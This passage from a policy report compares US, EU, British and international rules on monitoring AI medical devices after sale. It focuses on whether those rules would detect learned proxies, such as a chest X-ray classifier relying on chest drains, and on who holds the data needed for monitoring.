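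Regulators have published more specific advice about AI, but most of it is in guidance, which explains how a regulator interprets the law, or in drafts and proposals. Manufacturers are not legally required to follow any of these.

### Which American software counts as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most reached the market because the FDA found them "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. That comparison includes performance testing, but if the older device relied on chest drains as a proxy, a new one with the same weakness could perform just as well.

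The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The software must support health professionals and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a pneumothorax classifier is a device. A risk score based on health records may be excluded, in which case none of the FDA duties described below apply to it.

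In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion. The agency no longer intends to enforce device requirements against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's recent approach in this area as "somewhat deregulatory".

The independent-review condition offers some protection against proxies. A doctor who can see that a sepsis score rose because she ordered a blood culture can discount the increase. But she sees one patient at a time, and detecting a proxy usually requires comparing errors across many patients.

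A separate federal rule covers predictive models that developers supply with certified health-record software, whether or not the models are medical devices. Since January 2025, those developers have had to show hospitals how they validated a model and how they monitor its validity and fairness over time. They may mark results on external or local data as unavailable, although those results are the most likely to expose a proxy. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these disclosure requirements, a change that can take effect only through a final rule.

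### What American law requires after sale

Under Part 803 of Title 21 of the federal regulations, a manufacturer must tell the FDA when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals have lighter duties. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer, and it does not have to report malfunctions.

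Errors caused by a proxy are easy to overlook in such a system. Suppose a classifier misses a pneumothorax in a patient without a chest drain, and the radiologist, reassured by the software, misses it too. The patient deteriorates, and a second X-ray shows the collapsed lung. Staff may record this as the radiologist's mistake. Even if they report the software, a single report cannot show that most of the software's misses are in patients without drains.

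No general US rule requires manufacturers to measure how accurate their models are in use. Quality rules require every manufacturer to handle complaints, and the FDA can order a surveillance study for some moderate-risk and high-risk devices. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2022 federal law requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing cybersecurity vulnerabilities after sale. No similar requirement covers learned proxies or declining accuracy.

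### Updates approved in advance

The FDA reviews a device at one point and expects it to stay largely the same, so a significant change usually needs a new submission. Under a provision passed in 2022, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's August 2025 guidance on writing such plans for AI devices is not binding.

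Retraining under a plan could introduce a new proxy, as D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with random seeds suggest. Tests on data similar to the training data might not reveal it. A plan that set a minimum sensitivity for cases where the proxy and the target disagree would give better protection.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. It recommends that applicants report performance by subgroup and, for some devices, describe a plan for monitoring performance after sale. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on its B-list, which covers documents the agency intends to publish if resources permit. The Congressional Research Service mentioned no final version in June 2026.

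### American proposals for monitoring performance

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Congress later ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance and patient safety after deployment. The deadline was 90 days after Congress passed the agency's 2026 budget.

According to the Congressional Research Service, stakeholders disagree on whether the FDA needs such powers. Some argue that rules written for unchanging hardware suit AI poorly. Others say the existing powers are adequate and flexible, since the FDA can, for example, exempt some moderate-risk devices from review before sale, as it had considered doing for several types of AI radiology device. Such an exemption would make monitoring after sale more important, because there would be no earlier review to catch a proxy.

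In November 2026 the head of ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, said that the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable. ECRI also now accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems. Tracking performance, as the new project is meant to do, is more useful for finding a proxy than the incident reports the network could collect.

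American policy on generative AI is less developed. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative device, although in March it gave one patient-facing application a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up development and review. Its digital health advisory committee has discussed generative devices at two meetings. In August 2026 the agency issued a discussion paper, which creates no duties. Some commentators would prefer to regulate these systems more like health professionals than like devices.

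### The European Union

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is the binding text for medical devices. Article 83 requires manufacturers to gather and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime, and Article 84 requires a written plan for doing so.

The reporting schedule depends on the device's risk class. Under Article 85, makers of class I devices, the lowest-risk group, write a surveillance report and update it when necessary. Article 86 requires a periodic safety update report for the other classes, at least every two years for class IIa and every year for classes IIb and III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher.

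Article 72 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will add to these duties. The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse performance data, some of which may come from the hospitals that use the system, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Manufacturers may combine this monitoring with their existing surveillance. The requirements cover accuracy, robustness and the examination of training data for bias. The Act comes closer to addressing proxies than the Medical Device Regulation does, because examining the training data for bias could reveal that most pneumothorax patients in it had chest drains. But the Act does not prescribe a test for whether the system relies on such a pattern.

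Article 26 of the Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk system, such as hospitals, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and to inform the provider of risks. What a hospital looks for will therefore depend heavily on those instructions.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in the National Law Review. The later date covers AI medical devices that need independent assessment before sale, as class IIa and higher devices do. The Act's own list includes systems for the triage of emergency patients, so some hospital software may fall under the earlier date. Until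 the high-risk duties apply, the Medical Device Regulation is the main source of monitoring duties.

### Great Britain

Great Britain has recently adopted rules similar to the EU's. *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2024) require a manufacturer to run a surveillance system for each device, based on a written plan. The plan must include suitable indicators and threshold values, and a statistical method for deciding when incidents have significantly increased. The manufacturer must collect enough information for "an accurate characterisation of the performance of the device" and for a comparison with similar devices.

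The definition of an incident is broad enough to include errors caused by a proxy. It covers a deterioration in performance and an erroneous result from a diagnostic device that informs a treatment decision. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. A pneumothorax missed by the AI could therefore be reportable even if a doctor noticed the mistake in time.

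The table compares the US and EU deadlines for a manufacturer to report an event, counted from when it learns of the event.

| Event | United States | EU and Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 days | 10 days |
| Serious injury or deterioration in health | 30 days | 10 days if unanticipated, otherwise 15 |
| Serious threat to public health | 5 working days, if action is needed to prevent substantial harm | 2 days |
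| Significant rise in the number or severity of incidents | No separate report | Trend report, if the rise could significantly affect the assessment of risk |

British manufacturers must also write reports at least every three years for class I devices, every two years for class IIa and every year for most others. These must summarise the surveillance results and describe any corrective action. For devices above class I, they must also describe the population using the device, but they need not cover how well it works for different groups within that population. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, many manufacturers of AI devices place their own products in class I, where reports are least frequent.

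In Britain, makers of in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples taken from the body, must report a significant rise in erroneous results compared with the performance stated in the instructions. This duty would be particularly useful for finding proxies, but it applies only to these devices. A chest X-ray classifier is a general medical device, so its maker has only the ordinary duty to report a trend in incidents.

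The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), includes relevant examples in its *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software*, such as an AI tool that passes an abnormal X-ray as normal and a predictive algorithm that overestimates or underestimates a patient's risk of heart disease. The agency also notes that harm from software is usually indirect, for example through a delayed diagnosis. After an incident, the manufacturer's final report should include the root cause, which gives the manufacturer a reason to investigate a possible proxy. But the investigation begins only after someone has noticed and reported an error.

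The regulations have applied since 16 June 2025, but they exclude devices that healthcare establishments make in-house, according to MHRA's guidance on implementing them. A British hospital that built its own classifier would follow separate guidance. The EU also exempts in-house devices from much of its regulation, but hospitals must review their experience of using them and correct any problems.

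### British proposals

In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent body that advises the government, recommended changes to the British system. Its proposals have no legal force, and the government has not yet responded.

MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the commission's proposal for staged authorisation, in which hospitals first use a new model under close supervision and the manufacturer earns fuller approval by showing that it works. The commission also recommends continuous monitoring throughout a product's life, a searchable public source of safety information, and stronger enforcement powers. HTN reports that the commission wants more regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report declining performance, and fines for those that break the rules.

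Staged authorisation could expose a proxy early if the first hospitals differ enough from those that supplied the training data. If the first hospitals are well-equipped teaching hospitals where doctors insert drains early, the classifier could pass the supervised stage and then fail in an emergency department. The published summaries mention health equity as part of safety and performance but propose no test for learned proxies.

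In the commission's call for evidence, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current system is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more done on surveillance after sale. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures do not measure opinion among all clinicians, manufacturers or patients.

### The international draft

The most detailed advice on monitoring comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), dated 7 April, states that it is neither regulation nor guidance. Each country may adopt some or all of its ideas.

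The draft advises manufacturers to define performance measures for clinically relevant subgroups "where feasible", such as those based on demographics, disease subtype or deployment site. It also recommends deciding in advance what will prompt an investigation, such as a sustained fall in an important measure or a large gap between subgroups. A manufacturer could treat pneumothorax patients without drains as a relevant subgroup, but would first have to suspect that the drain affected the model's performance.

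Several of the forum's other recommendations would help an investigator with such a suspicion. Training and test data should represent different equipment and collection sites as well as different patients. The software should log inputs, outputs, model versions and, where available, heatmaps or the most influential inputs. An investigator could use these logs to check whether errors began with a particular update or were concentrated at one hospital. The forum also suggests investigating a model that clinicians often override, even if its technical measures look normal.

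The draft comes closest to addressing learned proxies in its discussion of data sources. It recommends that manufacturers consider confounding factors, and warns that health records may reflect clinical decisions shaped by cost or patients' preferences, so a model trained on them may not work everywhere. This is close to the problem of a sepsis model that relies on doctors' orders. The draft also recommends stress tests and "red teaming", in which a team looks for weaknesses. It does not recommend a time-cut test, or a test that changes only the suspected proxy.

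The table compares these texts' provisions for monitoring devices after sale. "Clinical follow-up" means studies of a device in ordinary use. A manufacturer may have to carry out these studies, and they can include confirmed diagnoses.

| Text | Legal force | Results by subgroup | Results by hospital | Confirmed outcomes | Test for a learned proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US incident-reporting rules | Binding | No | No | No | No |
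| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | No | No | Only through clinical follow-up | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Binding, but not yet applied to medical devices | No | No | No | No |
| British regulations of 2024 | Binding | No | No | Only through clinical follow-up | No |
| IMDRF draft | None | Where feasible | Where feasible | Needed for some suggested measures, such as sensitivity | No |

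The European and British duties to analyse performance are general, so a regulator could argue that an adequate analysis of a chest X-ray classifier has to include patients without chest drains. A manufacturer could reply that the law lets it choose the indicators in its own plan. The duty is much clearer once a manufacturer has found a proxy, because British law requires manufacturers to act as soon as possible when they identify a risk to performance or safety. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to correct proxies they know about, but little incentive to look for others.

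### Why a trend in incidents can miss the drain problem

A trend report is due only when incidents rise above the level the manufacturer expected. If a classifier has always missed 45% of pneumothoraces without drains, incidents may never rise, and no report would be due.

If drains become rare, the classifier makes more errors, but the manufacturer may not learn of it. Suppose a hospital sees 120 pneumothorax patients a year, and the classifier's sensitivity falls from 87% to 59%. Missed cases rise from about 16 a year to about 49. If staff report one missed case in 20, the manufacturer receives an average of 0.8 reports a year before the fall and 2.5 after. Even if sensitivity stayed at 87%, it would receive two or more reports in about 18% of years.

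Combining reports from many hospitals reduces this uncertainty but can hide a problem at one of them. With 25 such hospitals, the manufacturer would expect about 20 reports a year. If drains became rare at all 25, the number would rise to about 62, which would be easy to notice, but if they became rare at only one, it would rise to about 21, which would look like ordinary variation. The manufacturer needs results from each hospital to detect a change at only one, and none of the binding rules in the table requires them.

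### What recalls and incident reports reveal

Recalls show that authorised AI devices fail, but they provide little evidence about proxies. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues linked 60 of 950 FDA-authorised devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, a category that could include errors caused by a proxy as well as those caused by software bugs and many other faults.

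Incident reports often lack the detail needed to identify a cause. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviewed 429 reports and judged 108 potentially related to AI, but 148 contained too little information to decide. If reviewers cannot tell whether the AI contributed to an incident, they have little chance of telling whether it relied on a proxy such as a drain or a doctor's order. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the FDA's incident database and concluded that it is insufficient for assessing the safety and effectiveness of these devices.

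A small number of reports is weak evidence that proxies are rare, because the reporting system was designed for events that someone notices at the time, such as a pump stopping or a screen freezing. When a classifier misses an undrained pneumothorax, it produces an ordinary-looking negative result.

Few manufacturers seem to have planned to look for such errors. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of registered AI health tools. The review relied on public documents, so some manufacturers may have had unpublished plans.

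### Who has the data, the staff and the model

The law puts most of the responsibility for monitoring on manufacturers, but hospitals hold much of the evidence. IMDRF acknowledges that a manufacturer may depend on hospitals to collect the data it needs to track performance. A manufacturer can record every prediction its software makes and still not know which patients had the disease. Hospitals may also be reluctant to share records because of privacy law or the work involved. A manufacturer would struggle to meet a legal duty to report sensitivity unless hospitals were required, by law or contract, to supply diagnoses.

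Hospitals have reason to object to doing this work themselves. They would need staff to confirm diagnoses, record suspected proxies and analyse the results, perhaps for dozens of products. They can also rarely access a commercial model's training data or internal calculations, so they can't do shortcut testing or examine its activations. They can still compare subgroups and, if the software accepts edited files, test whether adding a chest drain to an image changes the output.

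The *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*, from Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, list healthcare providers' ability to monitor products as one of four main topics. The commission later proposed that contracts between manufacturers and providers set out each side's risk controls and commitments. According to HTN, it hopes this will prevent frontline staff from carrying the whole burden after deployment. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the commission, said the real test will be whether the National Health Service has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed.

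Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, argues that the move towards monitoring in use will benefit patients and developers only if someone enforces and pays for it. Small manufacturers may find it hard to run studies at many hospitals, and radiologists who check software have less time for patients. The extra work is therefore easiest to justify where a failure would be both dangerous and hard to notice, such as missing an undrained pneumothorax.

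Sharing the work would reduce the burden on both sides. In the earlier example, a single hospital might need 25 months to collect 50 undrained pneumothoraces. If 25 similar hospitals sent their results to the manufacturer, the manufacturer would have 50 in a month. IMDRF suggests a similar arrangement, in which local monitoring systems also contribute data to central repositories.

The pooled results could also help hospitals too small to measure sensitivity themselves. If the manufacturer measured sensitivity separately for patients with and without drains, a hospital could estimate the classifier's overall sensitivity from the share of its own pneumothorax patients who have drains. This assumes the classifier performs similarly across hospitals within each group, so the hospital would still need to check a sample of its own cases. Someone would also have to record drains consistently at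 all 25 hospitals.

Finally, someone must be able to act on the results. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, advises hospitals to decide, before they start using a product, who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management points out that this involves deciding when to override a single output, when to suspend the software across a unit, and when it is safe to use again. Schabacker also questions how much protection a human reviewer provides. If a radiologist only glances at an X-ray that the software has already read, the hospital does not know how often this catches a serious error unless it audits a sample.
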